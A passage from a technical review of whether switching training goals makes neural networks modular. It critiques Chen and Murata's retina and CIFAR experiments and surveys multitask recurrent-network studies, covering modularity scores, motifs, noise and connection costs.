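The second half of the journal paper provides another check on the link between Q and learning speed. Chen and Murata kept the goal fixed and multiplied only the connections between modules by 0.99 each epoch, recalculating the modules every ten epochs. This directly weakens the connections that lower Q, and the best version reached a Q of 0.5506. It learned cat and ship faster than the other fixed-goal networks, which supports the link. But it learned them more slowly than the switching networks had, although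 its Q was more than twice as high. This comparison is rough because the learning rates differed, but it suggests that switching speeds up later learning in some way that Q does not measure.

One of the controls also shows that single runs are unreliable. In each epoch, Chen and Murata shrank a new random 90% of the connections. Over hundreds of epochs, this shrinks every connection at almost the same rate, so it should have nearly the same effect as shrinking all of them each epoch. Yet the network with random shrinkage learned new classes about as fast as the plain fixed-goal network, while the network with all connections shrunk learned them faster. Unless the two procedures differ in some way that the paper does not mention, chance can produce a difference of this size.

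### Switching intervals from 1 to 100 epochs

Only the conference paper varied the switching interval. It does not describe any shrinkage of the weights or report Q. Its main measure is how fast a network relearns the airplane class, the first goal in every sequence, after training on other classes.

Chen and Murata used airplane and ship as the two goals and tried switching between them every 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 epochs. The fixed-goal networks reached more than 98% accuracy on their own class. The switching networks were less accurate, but learned each goal faster as training went on. After 600 epochs, they needed only a few epochs of airplane training to reach 96.5% accuracy. They also learned airplane faster than a network that had trained only on ship.

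The ship network had never been trained to recognize airplanes, whereas each switching network had trained on them for 300 epochs. The ship network therefore had no knowledge of airplanes to forget, though Chen and Murata treat it as a network that has catastrophically forgotten its earlier goals. The comparison shows that the switching networks retained something useful about airplanes, which a network can do without having modules.

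The learning rates, 0.1 for switching goals and 0.01 for fixed goals, were also further apart than in the journal paper. Chen and Murata state that the learning rate alone could not close the gap, but they report no run that tests this.

They then increased the number of goals from two to ten, adding the classes in a set order. At an interval of one epoch, the best accuracy fell as the number of goals rose. The drop was smaller at longer intervals, as we would expect when the network has more time to specialise in each goal. At an interval of one epoch, the switching networks also relearned airplane faster than the ship network learned it, and the networks with fewer goals were faster. This advantage shrank at longer intervals, and at 100 epochs it reversed for networks with more than six goals.

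From this, Chen and Murata conclude that a large set of goals needs a short interval, while a small set can benefit from a longer one, because accuracy improves and relearning suffers little. As practical advice this fits their results. It doesn't tell us which interval is best for modularity, however, because the schedule changed several things at once. Training stopped at the end of the first full round of goals to reach 600 epochs, which has the following consequences at an interval of 100:

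| Number of goals | Total epochs | Times each goal applied | Epochs since airplane | Last goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 3 | 100 | Ship |
| 3 | 600 | 2 | 200 | Automobile |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2 | 400 | Cat |
| 6 | 600 | 1 | 500 | Deer |
| 8 | 800 | 1 | 700 | Frog |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 900 | Truck |

With more than six goals, the network trained on airplane for 100 epochs, then on other classes for at least 600, and never returned to any goal. The reversal therefore occurred only in networks that went through a list of tasks once, which is the standard setup for producing catastrophic forgetting. It doesn't show what happens when many goals keep returning at long intervals. Testing that would require giving every network the same number of rounds.

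The last goal may matter too. The comparison network had just trained on ship, which Chen and Murata describe as close to airplane. The networks with seven, eight and nine goals had just spent 100 epochs on dog, frog and horse, so part of their disadvantage may come from starting further from airplane.

The two papers also disagree about the effect of adding goals. In the conference paper, more goals made networks slower to relearn airplane, while in the journal paper, more goals made them faster to learn a class that had never been a goal. A network with more goals may remember airplane less well because it has practised it less often and less recently, but it may also have learned patterns that suit a wider range of classes.

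### The evidence from motifs

The conference paper used network motifs instead of Q. Motifs are small wiring patterns that occur more often in a network than in random networks. Kashtan and Alon had found that MVG produced two four-node motifs, the bifan and the diamond. In a bifan, two nodes connect to the same two others. In a diamond, one node connects to two others, which both connect to a fourth.

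Chen and Murata again used channels as nodes, but discarded the q% of connections in each layer whose filters had the lowest variance. They counted the motifs and subtracted the average count for ten networks with random weights, pruned in the same way. The switching networks had more bifans and diamonds than the random ones, and fewer versions of these patterns with one connection missing. The difference was clearest at q = 20. The fixed-goal networks showed the same tendency less strongly. Chen and Murata infer that the switching networks were more modular.

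The networks were too large for the researchers to calculate Z-scores, which would have compared each difference with the variation among random networks. We therefore can't tell from the counts how unusual the differences are. The caveat about learning rates also applies here, since the fixed-goal networks trained at a tenth of the rate.

A more basic weakness is that these motifs don't require modules. Suppose 80% of the possible connections between two neighbouring layers survive, as at q = 20. If the surviving connections are random, two channels in the first layer and two in the second form a complete bifan with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The probability that exactly one of the four connections is missing is also 41%. If instead a fifth of the channels in the first layer have lost all their connections and the rest have kept all of theirs, the number of connections is the same, but the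 share of complete bifans rises to about 64% and the pattern with one missing connection disappears.

That is the result Chen and Murata found, but the active channels in this example form a single, fully connected block. A few weak channels could produce the same result. High learning rates can silence channels permanently, so the tenfold difference in learning rates might have contributed, though neither paper checked for this.

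The cutoff at which the evidence was clearest also keeps too many connections for the modules to be very separate. If we divide both layers into two equal halves, only 50% of the possible connections lie within the modules. When 80% of all possible connections survive, at least 60% of those between the modules must survive too.

### What else a switching schedule changes

A network that has switched goals for 600 epochs differs from a fixed-goal network in ways unrelated to modularity. It has learned to recognise more classes, and how recently it last trained on each one varies. It also never settles, because every switch produces new errors. A fixed-goal network that classifies 98% of its training images correctly makes few large errors and may have become specialised for one narrow task. Any of these differences could make later learning faster.

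Other groups' experiments show that faster learning does not depend on the features of Chen and Murata's method. In *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving*, Mayo, Scott and colleagues (2023) divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and alternated between them every 1 to 15 epochs. They used ordinary gradient descent and repeated each simulation 30 times with new starting weights and new groups. After each switch, the network had forgotten much of the old task, but it relearned the task faster than it had first learned it, and relearning sped up with practice. Longer intervals caused more forgetting. The network knew which task applied and had separate outputs for each, so the tasks did not contradict each other as the airplane and truck tasks do.

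Mayo and colleagues suggest an explanation that comes close to modularity. Both tasks push some weights in the same direction and others in opposite directions, while some weights are pushed by only one task. Opposing pushes cancel out, but the other weights can grow. Over time, the network would then rely on weights that serve both tasks or only one, and knowledge of the two tasks would become partly separate. They did not measure whether this happened, and weights that serve one task need not form a group in the network. An experimenter could easily test the explanation by recording the gradients from both tasks and checking which weights each task pushes, and in which direction.

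The learning of new classes also has a precedent in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (Davidson and Mozer, 2019). Davidson and Mozer trained a standard convolutional network on ten yes-or-no questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as whether there was a red object, adding one question at a time. Half of the examples in each stage came from the new question and the rest from earlier ones, and an extra input indicated which question to answer. The second question took more training than the first, but from the third on, each new question took less than the one before. Results from only two tasks may therefore be a poor guide to results from many.

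That pattern resembles Chen and Murata's results with two to eight goals, but Davidson and Mozer mixed the old and new questions instead of alternating between them. Learning many related tasks can therefore speed up the next one without switching. Networks also don't need a special training regime to recover old knowledge. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) reports that networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on long sequences of tasks became more accurate overall when data from earlier tasks occasionally returned.

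Chen later applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. *Designing Neural Network for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting Inspired by Brain Modularity*, the final report on the research grant, describes agents that repeatedly trained in other environments as well as their immediate one. In an unfamiliar environment, their performance fell less than that of agents trained only in the immediate one. The report's keywords include C-RAN, a way of centralising the processing in mobile-phone networks, which is also the setting of *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Management in C-RAN for Dynamic Environment* (Chen and Murata, 2021). The grant report gives no modularity scores for these agents, and wider experience alone could have made them more robust.

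## Networks that are told which task to perform

With a goal cue, as noted at the start, one set of weights can satisfy both retina goals. If the cue u is 1 for AND and 0 for OR, the correct answer is yes whenever

l + r − u > ½

which is the same as a majority vote among l, r and 1 − u. When the goal switches, the cue shifts the output neuron's threshold. Giving each task its own outputs also removes the conflict between goals, because no output then has to give two answers to the same image.

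Experimenters who use a cue usually mix the tasks throughout training instead of holding each goal for a long interval. As in the fast limit described earlier, this amounts to gradient descent on the sum of the losses. But with a cue, the same weights can be right for every task, so the minimum of the sum need not be a compromise between tasks. Mixed training with a cue is therefore more like training on one large fixed goal than like MVG. It can test whether shared subgoals produce modules, but not whether switching goals does.

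### Two tasks at once in a feedforward network

Long before Kashtan and Alon's experiments, researchers were asking whether a network trained on two tasks would divide its hidden neurons between them. A standard test was the "what and where" task of Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989). The input is one of nine shapes in one of nine positions on a 5 × 5 grid. Nine outputs indicate the shape, and nine others indicate the position. Rueckl and colleagues found that networks learned this more easily if each task had its own hidden neurons. A hidden neuron that serves both tasks can receive conflicting corrections.

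Ordinary training does not produce this division. *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001) describes it as well known that gradient descent tends to spread the processing over the whole hidden layer, with "no spontaneous emergence of modularity". The conflicting corrections make a shared neuron less efficient, but each training step only adds them up, and nothing in the update rule assigns the neuron to one task.

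Bullinaria then evolved the wiring. Each of 200 networks inherited its learning rates and the number of hidden neurons connected to each set of outputs, but started with random weights and learned by gradient descent. With 18 hidden neurons and squared error as the loss, almost no hidden neurons were shared between sets of outputs after some generations. With cross-entropy, the networks evolved to share all their hidden neurons, and they learned better than the modular ones. With 36 hidden neurons, cross-entropy gave the same result. Under squared error, modules evolved in only some runs, and changing the random seed could be enough to change the outcome.

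Modules are therefore not always the better design, even for two unrelated tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that squared error multiplies the correction p − y by p(1 − p), which is close to zero when an output is near the wrong extreme. Conflicting corrections that push an output there would then take longer to undo. A replication of the retina experiment needs to report its loss function, because it could determine whether modules help.

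### Tasks that depend on context

Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, found conditions in which gradient descent does separate the hidden neurons. Their networks had one hidden layer and typically received three relevant yes-or-no features, four irrelevant ones, and a cue indicating which of two contexts applied. In each context, the network had to perform up to 20 tasks, each a different way of sorting the inputs into two categories. The researchers drew the sorting rules at random and separately for each context, so the contexts used the same features but were not designed to share subgoals.

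A small example shows why a context can require separate neurons. Let the network report feature A when u = 1 and feature B when u = 0. Writing each input as (A, B, u), the answer is yes for (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and no for (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Both pairs add up to (1, 1, 1). Any weighted sum of the inputs therefore gives the two yes cases the same total as the two no cases, so no threshold can separate them. Two hidden neurons solve the problem:

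h₁ = max(0, A + u − 1)

h₂ = max(0, B − u)

The first is active only when u = 1 and the second only when u = 0, and their sum is the correct answer. Johnston and Fusi call this arrangement explicit modularity and measure it by the share of hidden neurons that are active in one context and nearly silent in the other.

They also distinguish implicit modularity, in which all the neurons take part in both contexts but the activity varies along different directions in each. If we plot a network's activity as a point, with one axis per neuron, implicit modularity is a rotated version of explicit modularity. Which kind appeared depended on the form of the inputs and the number of tasks:

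| Inputs | Few tasks per context | Many tasks per context |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature has its own direction | Separate neurons | Separate neurons |
| Features thoroughly mixed | No modules | Separate directions only |

In the mixed inputs, a single input neuron might respond only to green squares, rather than separate neurons responding to green and to squares. These inputs have many more dimensions, and a threshold can already pick out the right answers, so the network doesn't have to separate the contexts.

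A network can solve any number of these tasks by handling the two contexts separately. With only one task, it may do equally well by splitting the inputs according to some other feature. The number of tasks matters because each additional task rules out some of these other splits.

To explain the effect of the inputs, Johnston and Fusi trained some networks on only the unmixed component of the input and others on only the mixed component. Explicit modules began to disappear at about the point where networks learned faster from the mixed component than from the unmixed one. Adding irrelevant features slowed learning from the mixed component, so the modules persisted at higher levels of mixing.

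Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, found that the variance of the initial weights also determined how their networks represented two contexts. The hidden layer tends to keep the random mixture it started with when the initial weights are large, while training shapes more of its structure when they are small. Johnston and Fusi also report that their results depend on the initial weights.

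Each of these modules serves a whole context, whereas Kashtan and Alon's retina modules served subgoals that both goals needed. The retina task with a cue does not create the pressure that produced Johnston and Fusi's modules, because once the network has computed l and r, the remaining step is a majority vote, which needs only one threshold. The two goals differ only in how many objects they require. A network could therefore use the same neurons under both goals, and a search for neurons that are active under only one goal would miss the left and right modules.

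Within a context, however, Johnston and Fusi's networks did learn a representation that several tasks could share. When they learned one task, their hidden activity mainly represented the feature combination that the task needed. When they learned ten, it represented all three relevant features in a regular way, so that a classifier trained on some combinations of features also worked on others. Johnston and Fusi's *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports the same effect in networks that learned several tasks without contexts. These representations need not give each feature its own neurons.

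Kashtan and Alon expected modules to help with related goals, and tests of later learning partly support this. Johnston and Fusi gave trained networks a third context. The networks with unmixed inputs, which had formed modules, learned it faster if it used the same rules as an old context, but the networks with the most mixed inputs could learn faster if its rules were new. Because the networks differed in their inputs as well as their modules, we can't tell how much the modules contributed. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026), a later version of the paper, extends the argument to complex behaviour in general, but still reports that separate groups of neurons form only when the inputs have few dimensions.

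### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

In a recurrent network, the hidden neurons also send signals to one another, so the network's activity at one moment affects what it does next. This lets it remember a stimulus after the stimulus has gone. If r is the list of activities and x is the input, the usual rule is

rₜ = (1 − α) rₜ₋₁ + α f( W_rec rₜ₋₁ + W_in xₜ + b )

where W_rec contains the weights between hidden neurons, W_in the weights from the inputs, and f is the activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its output. Experimenters usually add some noise. To train the network, they unroll it in time, treat each moment as a layer, and use backpropagation as before.

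Yang and colleagues (2019) trained networks of 256 such neurons on 20 tasks adapted from experiments on animals. Some tasks required the network to respond in the direction of a stimulus and others in the opposite direction, either at once or after a delay. Other tasks required it to choose the stronger of two stimuli, sometimes while ignoring input from one of two senses, or to judge whether two stimuli matched. Many tasks therefore shared subgoals, such as remembering a direction. One of 20 cue inputs stayed on throughout each trial to indicate the task.

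At each training step, Yang and colleagues used 64 trials of a single, randomly chosen task, so the goal technically changed at nearly every step. But because the cue identified the task, the network could satisfy all the goals together, and the random order amounted to ordinary mixed training.

To find out which neurons took part in which tasks, Yang and colleagues calculated a task variance. For neuron i and task A, they presented many different stimuli and measured how much the neuron's activity varied between them:

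TVᵢ(A) = the variance of rᵢ across stimuli, averaged over the trial

A neuron that responds the same way to every stimulus scores zero, even if the task cue keeps it active. Each neuron then has a profile of 20 numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups neurons with similar profiles.

In the main example, the neurons fell into about 15 clusters. Silencing one cluster mainly impaired performance on tasks that required a response in the opposite direction. Two others each specialised in decisions based on a single sense. Another served both immediate and delayed decisions. The clusters thus corresponded to steps shared by several tasks, not simply to individual tasks.

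In the two tasks that required the network to ignore one sense, its layout was closest to that of the retina network. One group of neurons processed the first sense, another processed the second, and a third received signals from both and made the decision. When Yang and colleagues silenced the first group, the network could no longer decide by the first sense when the second was also present, but other tasks were unaffected. Silencing the third group impaired all the decision tasks. The cue to use one sense suppressed the group that processed the other, so the network switched tasks by closing one path, much as the gated linear networks did.

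Yang and colleagues also tested whether the specialisation was aligned with individual neurons. They rotated the activities at random, which mixes the neurons together, and recalculated how selective each neuron was for one task over another. The new distribution of selectivity clearly differed from the original. Training had therefore aligned the specialisation with individual neurons, which it has no tendency to do in the plain linear networks discussed earlier.

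The clusters did not appear in every network. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks, one for each combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two kinds of starting weights, four strengths of weight penalty, and four strengths of activity penalty. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), which keep rising as the input grows, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh, which level off, had only two, the lowest number the algorithm could return. None of the simple recurrent networks with tanh or rectified tanh learned all 20 tasks, so the comparison depends on the other architecture, which adds gates. The penalties and the starting weights had much less effect than the activation function.

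Task variance can't be used to compare these networks with ones trained on a fixed goal, because a network trained on one task has only one task variance value for each neuron and so no profile across tasks to cluster. The experiment shows that a network with the right activation function will divide a set of related tasks into shared steps. It doesn't show whether the same network, trained on a single task, would have developed separate parts for that task's steps.

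### Training the tasks one after another

Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the tasks in sequence, with 400,000 trials of each task before the next. With ordinary training, performance on earlier tasks fell as the network learned new ones, so they added a penalty for changing weights that had been important for previous tasks. The final stage mixed the two tasks that required ignoring one sense.

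In networks with the penalty, most neurons took part in both of these tasks about equally. Networks that learned in the same order without the penalty kept distinct specialised groups, so the penalty rather than the order seems to have caused the difference. Networks in which some weights were fixed also had fewer specialised neurons. If old weights are hard to change, the network has to fit new tasks into the remaining connections, and it may not be able to give each task its own neurons.

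Training went through the list of tasks only once, so this experiment doesn't show what repeated switching would do. It suggests that methods for preventing forgetting can reduce modularity. Chen and Murata hoped that modules would prevent forgetting, but a network can also retain its old tasks while being less modular.

### Dynamical motifs

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied what the clusters compute. They trained similar networks on 15 tasks, again with a cue, and searched for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that the network stays in as long as its input doesn't change. A network can remember a direction with a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. The stimulus moves the activity to one point on the ring, where it stays after the stimulus ends. Driscoll and colleagues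 call such a structure, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

The networks used the same motifs for different tasks. For example, a network trained to respond towards a remembered direction or away from it used one ring for both tasks. The cue determined where on the ring the stimulus moved the activity. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so limited network size does not explain the sharing.

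A network trained on only one memory task also reused a motif. It stored the direction in a ring and then rotated that ring into position to drive the response. Reuse can therefore occur whenever two stages of a task need similar computations. It doesn't require several goals, let alone switching between them.

To identify the neurons involved, Driscoll and colleagues calculated the variance separately for each period of each task, such as the stimulus, the memory delay and the response. Networks trained with different settings grouped the periods similarly. Untrained networks matched them less closely, so the grouping came from training and not just from the inputs. This measure could be adapted to compare a single-task network with a multitask one, since even a single task has several periods.

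The lesion tests linked the clusters to the motifs. Silencing one cluster impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. In these tasks, it disrupted the fixed points of the response period but left those of the stimulus period almost unchanged. Silencing a cluster that was active when the network had to respond opposite the stimulus had little effect on tasks that required a response towards it. Driscoll and colleagues note that the boundaries between clusters depend on an arbitrary cutoff, so the exact number of clusters means little.

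After an initial phase of learning, Driscoll and colleagues' networks could also learn a new task quickly by reconfiguring the motifs they already had. Yang and colleagues had earlier run a stricter test. They trained networks to respond towards a stimulus, to respond towards it after a delay, and to respond away from it. These networks then learned to respond away from the stimulus after a delay. They learned this faster than networks trained on less closely related tasks, and could do so even when only the weights from the new task's cue were allowed to change. Those weights have the same role as the small final module in the retina experiment, since changing them is enough to recombine the existing parts.

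### Why the activation function matters

In Driscoll and colleagues' experiments, networks with tanh neurons also shared motifs and grouped the task periods similarly. But each motif involved most of the neurons, so the clusters were not visible in individual neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) re-examines networks of this kind by looking for modules in combinations of neurons.

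Driscoll and colleagues attribute the difference to whether activity can be negative. Motifs that would interfere with each other need to occupy perpendicular directions. If activity can be negative, two neurons can both take part in two perpendicular motifs, for instance with the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1). If it can't, perpendicular motifs have to use separate neurons, because every term in the dot product of two patterns is zero or positive, and the sum is zero only if no neuron is active in both.

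Non-negative output can't be the whole explanation, because rectified tanh is never negative but usually produced the minimum number of clusters in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They instead pointed out that tanh and rectified tanh level off. Both explanations could be right, since a function might have to avoid both negative values and leveling off to produce clear clusters. Under either explanation, the choice between ReLU and tanh could matter more than the switching schedule in a retina replication, and a negative result with tanh would be weak evidence about other networks.

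### When tasks share everything

Turner and Barak asked how much networks share between tasks when the experimenter does as little as possible to encourage or prevent sharing (*The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, 2023). They gave each task its own input and output, and trained tanh networks on pairs of simple tasks, such as holding one of two values or producing a rhythm. These tasks require different kinds of attractors, which are sets of states that the network's activity moves towards and then stays in.

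They compared three ways of training. In the "gated" setting, one task was active at a time and the loss ignored the other task's output. In the "orthogonal" setting, the other task's output had to be zero. In the "parallel" setting, both tasks ran during the same trial.

Turner and Barak trained 30 networks on each pair of tasks in the gated and orthogonal settings. In the gated networks, both tasks used the same attractor or neighbouring parts of it, and a linear classifier could almost never identify the current task from the network's activity. In the orthogonal networks, the attractors were separate. Both settings used the same tasks, so the requirement to keep the idle output at zero caused the separation.

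Turner and Barak trace the sharing to the order in which attractors form. Early in training, all activity dies away to zero. Once training on one task has created an attractor, the recurrent connections draw the other task's activity towards it as well. If the network can reduce both losses there, gradient descent does not push it to form another. When Turner and Barak trained networks on two to six tasks that each required holding a value, the gated networks developed a single unstable direction, however many tasks they had learned. In the other two settings, the number of unstable directions grew in proportion to the number of tasks.

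Learning tended to produce shared attractors, but separate ones could also be stable. An orthogonal network that continued training in the gated setting, with added noise, kept its attractors separate, because the loss in that setting did not favor merging attractors that already worked. A temporary requirement for separation can therefore leave a lasting division, unlike in the 2005 circuits.

Turner and Barak conclude that "without specific incentives, modularity in RNNs may not spontaneously emerge". The retina task contains one such incentive, because the network has to recognise the left and right objects in the same image. This makes it similar to the parallel setting, where one shared memory is not enough. But the separate attractors in that setting only have to occupy different directions, and in a tanh network each direction can involve all the neurons.

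*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar mixture of sharing and separation. Each of its 20 networks learned five choice tasks at once. Four tasks used largely overlapping directions, and the cue became mostly redundant for them after training. The fifth task needed a different computation because it presented the options one after another and so required memory. It used a nearly perpendicular set of directions and still depended on the cue.

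### More tasks in smaller networks

The experiments so far measured what neurons do. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, measured how they are connected. They used Yang and colleagues' tasks, trained networks on different numbers of them, and calculated a version of Q for the recurrent weights:

Q = (1/m) · Σᵢⱼ ( Aᵢⱼ − kᵢ(in) · kⱼ(out) / m )

Here Aᵢⱼ is the absolute value of the weight between neurons i and j, and m is the sum of these values over all weights. kᵢ(in) is the sum for weights entering neuron i, and kⱼ(out) is the sum for weights leaving neuron j. The main sum includes only pairs of neurons in the same module.

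With 64 or 32 recurrent neurons, Q had no apparent relation to the number of tasks. With 25 or 16 neurons, networks with more tasks had a higher Q. The difference was clearest for networks with three tasks, whose Q was similar to the others' at 64 neurons but well below theirs at 16. Wu and Gu averaged five runs per condition and give the values only as curves.

This is the closest the multitask experiments come to comparing many goals with few on a structural measure. Wu and Gu interpret the relation as an adaptation to limited space, in which modules let a small network reuse its circuits. However, the networks with 25 and 16 neurons also performed worse, so the relation appeared where the tasks had become too hard. Wu and Gu also did not compare Q with its value after shuffling the weights. If networks that perform poorly develop a few very large weights, Q can rise even when those weights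 are in random places, much as it does by chance in small, sparse networks. Shuffling each trained network's weights and recalculating Q would show how much of the increase came from their arrangement.

Wu and Gu also grew networks by adding connections during training. The title of their paper refers to incremental learning, but they did not add tasks incrementally. A network of 84 neurons started with no recurrent connections and gained 10 every 500 batches until it had 800, about 11% of the possible number. Networks grown this way had a higher Q than networks that started with all 800, whether the new connections were random, favoured nearby neurons, or followed a mixture of the two rules.

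The tasks did not determine where the new connections went, so they could affect Q only through the connections' weights. Here too, unequal weights may explain part of the result. Reaching 800 connections takes 80 rounds, or about 40,000 batches, so the first connections had roughly 80 times as long to train as the last. If longer training made the older connections stronger, the weights would be more unequal than in a network that started with all its connections, whatever the tasks.

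### Recurrent networks without a cue

A recurrent network may not need a cue from the experimenter. If recent inputs reveal the current goal, the network can infer it and keep track of it in its activity. Its weights then don't have to change when the goal switches, so being easy to rewire helps it no more than it helps a network with a cue. A fair version of MVG needs inputs that look the same under every goal, as the retina images do, and a network that doesn't receive its own errors as input.

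In some recent work, networks have to infer the context as part of the task. *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* describes networks with little built-in structure that received no explicit context signal and had to discover the context from experience. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) adds a separate system that infers the context, determines whether it is familiar, and selects the computation to reuse. Kashtan and Alon's networks, by contrast, had no means of identifying the context.

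*Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) trained recurrent networks on two tasks in alternating phases. At each switch, the next task came at a level of difficulty the network had not yet met. Networks with an added module modelled on the cerebellum progressed faster than ordinary recurrent networks with the same number of parameters. But the researchers built this module in, and they measured how fast the networks learned, not whether further modules formed. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) also used built-in recurrent modules, and sent the inputs for each task to a different one.

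### Modules from noise, without switching

If the cue and the shared subgoals aren't enough to produce modules, something else has to favour separate neurons. Qian and colleagues, from Ila Fiete's group at MIT, tested whether noise does, using the same four-function task on which plain gradient descent had not produced modules. During training, they added noise to each neuron's activity h, with variance proportional to |h|^α.

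When α was 0, so that the noise was the same for every neuron, no modules formed. When it was 1 or 2, so that more active neurons were noisier, the connections divided into four groups, one for each function. For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds on average

σ² · Σ w² |h|^α

to the squared error, where σ sets the strength of the noise and w is a weight leaving the neuron. With α = 0, this is a penalty on the squared weights, which doesn't change when we rotate the hidden layer. With larger α, it also depends on how active each neuron is. Qian and colleagues obtained modules without any noise by adding a penalty of this form to the loss.

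The earlier example with squares shows how noise can favour separation. A network could compute 2a² + 2b² either from a² and b² or from (a + b)² and (a − b)². If each neuron has independent noise proportional to its activity (α = 2), the variance of the output is

separate neurons: σ² (4a⁴ + 4b⁴)

mixed neurons: σ² (2a⁴ + 12a²b² + 2b⁴)

When a and b are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mixed version has a third more variance on average, so training with noise favours the separate one. But if a and b follow a normal distribution with mean zero and equal variance, both versions have the same average variance. So whether noise produces modules can depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the network.

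The activation function mattered here too. Under the same penalty, networks with tanh or sigmoid neurons were less modular than those with Qian and colleagues' version of ReLU. This version can be slightly negative, which a sigmoid cannot, but it never levels off as tanh and sigmoid do. Levelling off therefore seems to have mattered more than sign in these networks. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' result for rectified tanh, though the two experiments used different measures and kinds of network.

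One variant is more like the retina task because the network had to mix two of the four results at the end. The penalty kept all four channels separate until the last layer, which did the mixing. A retina network with this kind of noise might therefore develop left and right modules when trained on AND alone, without switching goals. The number of examples needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of channels, but this should not be an obstacle for the retina task, which has only two halves and 256 images.

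### Reuse and separation

A component can serve several tasks without having its own neurons, and a group of neurons can be separate without serving more than one task. The modules that Kashtan and Alon found in the retina networks did both: each half of the image had its own neurons, and both goals used them. Sorted in this way, the experiments fall into four groups:

| Outcome | Where it occurred |
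|---|---|
| Reuse in separate neurons | Yang and colleagues' networks with ReLU or softplus; Driscoll and colleagues' networks with non-negative activity |
| Reuse without separate neurons | Driscoll and colleagues' tanh networks; Turner and Barak's gated networks |
| Separation without reuse across goals | Johnston and Fusi's networks with unmixed inputs (one group per context); Qian and colleagues' networks with activity-dependent noise (only one goal) |
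| Neither | Johnston and Fusi's networks with mixed inputs and few tasks; Qian and colleagues' networks without noise |

Turner and Barak's orthogonal networks separated their attractors by direction, which doesn't necessarily mean that the attractors used separate neurons. Wu and Gu's networks don't fit into the table because Q doesn't measure what a module computes or how many tasks use it.

The networks in the first row had a cue, shared subgoals and a suitable activation function, and they learned all their tasks together. An experimenter could test whether switching adds anything by keeping the cue and training the same network on the same tasks in long alternating blocks, with the same total number of trials per task. Removing the cue as well would bring the experiment closer to MVG, but only for tasks whose inputs don't reveal the goal.

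## How limits on connections and activity change the outcome

Kashtan and Alon's networks evolved under limits on inputs and size as well as under switching goals. If a fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent fails to become modular under MVG, the cause could be the learning rule or the absence of those limits. Some limits produce modules even when the goal never changes, so a replication has to separate their effect from the effect of switching goals.

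### Connection costs in evolved networks

Clune and colleagues evolved retina networks for 25,000 generations under the fixed goal L AND R. In 50 runs, selection depended only on performance. In another 50, a quarter of the selection decisions also took into account a connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. In further runs, they tested how fast perfect networks adapted when the goal switched once. The table gives medians, except in the third row.

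| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

A penalty based only on the number of connections also increased modularity and performance. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not, so the increase required selection for fewer connections, not just mutations that produced sparser networks.

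The rise in Q overstates how far the networks separated the subgoals. Clune and colleagues also used a task with no separable parts, detecting whether any four pixels were black. The connection cost raised Q on that task too, though to a lower level than on the retina task. Even among random networks, those with a lower connection cost tended to be more modular. The division of the inputs is better evidence of separation, because it matches the two halves of the retina task and never occurred without the connection cost.

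Part of the faster adaptation may also come from having fewer connections, however they are arranged. The algorithm changed each weight with probability 2/n, where n is the number of connections, so each offspring received about two weight changes whatever its size. A network with a third as many connections therefore received any particular change three times as often, and any particular pair of changes about nine times as often. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that a connection cost also made networks hierarchical, and that hierarchy sped up adaptation even after they controlled for modularity.

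Clune and colleagues compared a connection cost with modularly varying goals (MVG), though they give the modularity scores only as curves. At its best switching rate, MVG without the cost produced about as much modularity as the cost did under a fixed goal. Combining the two produced more modularity than the cost alone.

Mutations could connect any two neurons in neighbouring layers, so these networks had no cap on inputs per neuron. MVG can make evolved retina networks more modular without a cap or a connection cost, which is evidence that limits don't fully explain the 2005 result. This doesn't show whether gradient descent can do the same, because these networks could still gain or lose whole connections.

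### Penalties on weights

Gradient descent needs a cost with a slope, so experimenters penalise the sizes of the weights instead of counting connections. The choice of penalty matters. Suppose a linear network has to copy two inputs to two outputs through two hidden neurons. It can give each input its own neuron, or it can let each neuron carry an equal mixture of both:

| Hidden neurons | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
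|---|---|---|
| One for each input | 4 | 4 |
| Both mixed | 4 | 5.66 |

Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, so it favours neither separate nor shared neurons. An L1 penalty, which uses the absolute values, favours separate neurons, but it also favours using as few neurons as possible. The L1 penalty is 2 for passing an input through one neuron and 2.83 for dividing it equally between two.

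Qian and colleagues obtained sparse connections from an L1 penalty but no modules, perhaps because most neurons became inactive and few remained to form groups. In deeper networks, the sparsity also made their measure of modularity unstable.

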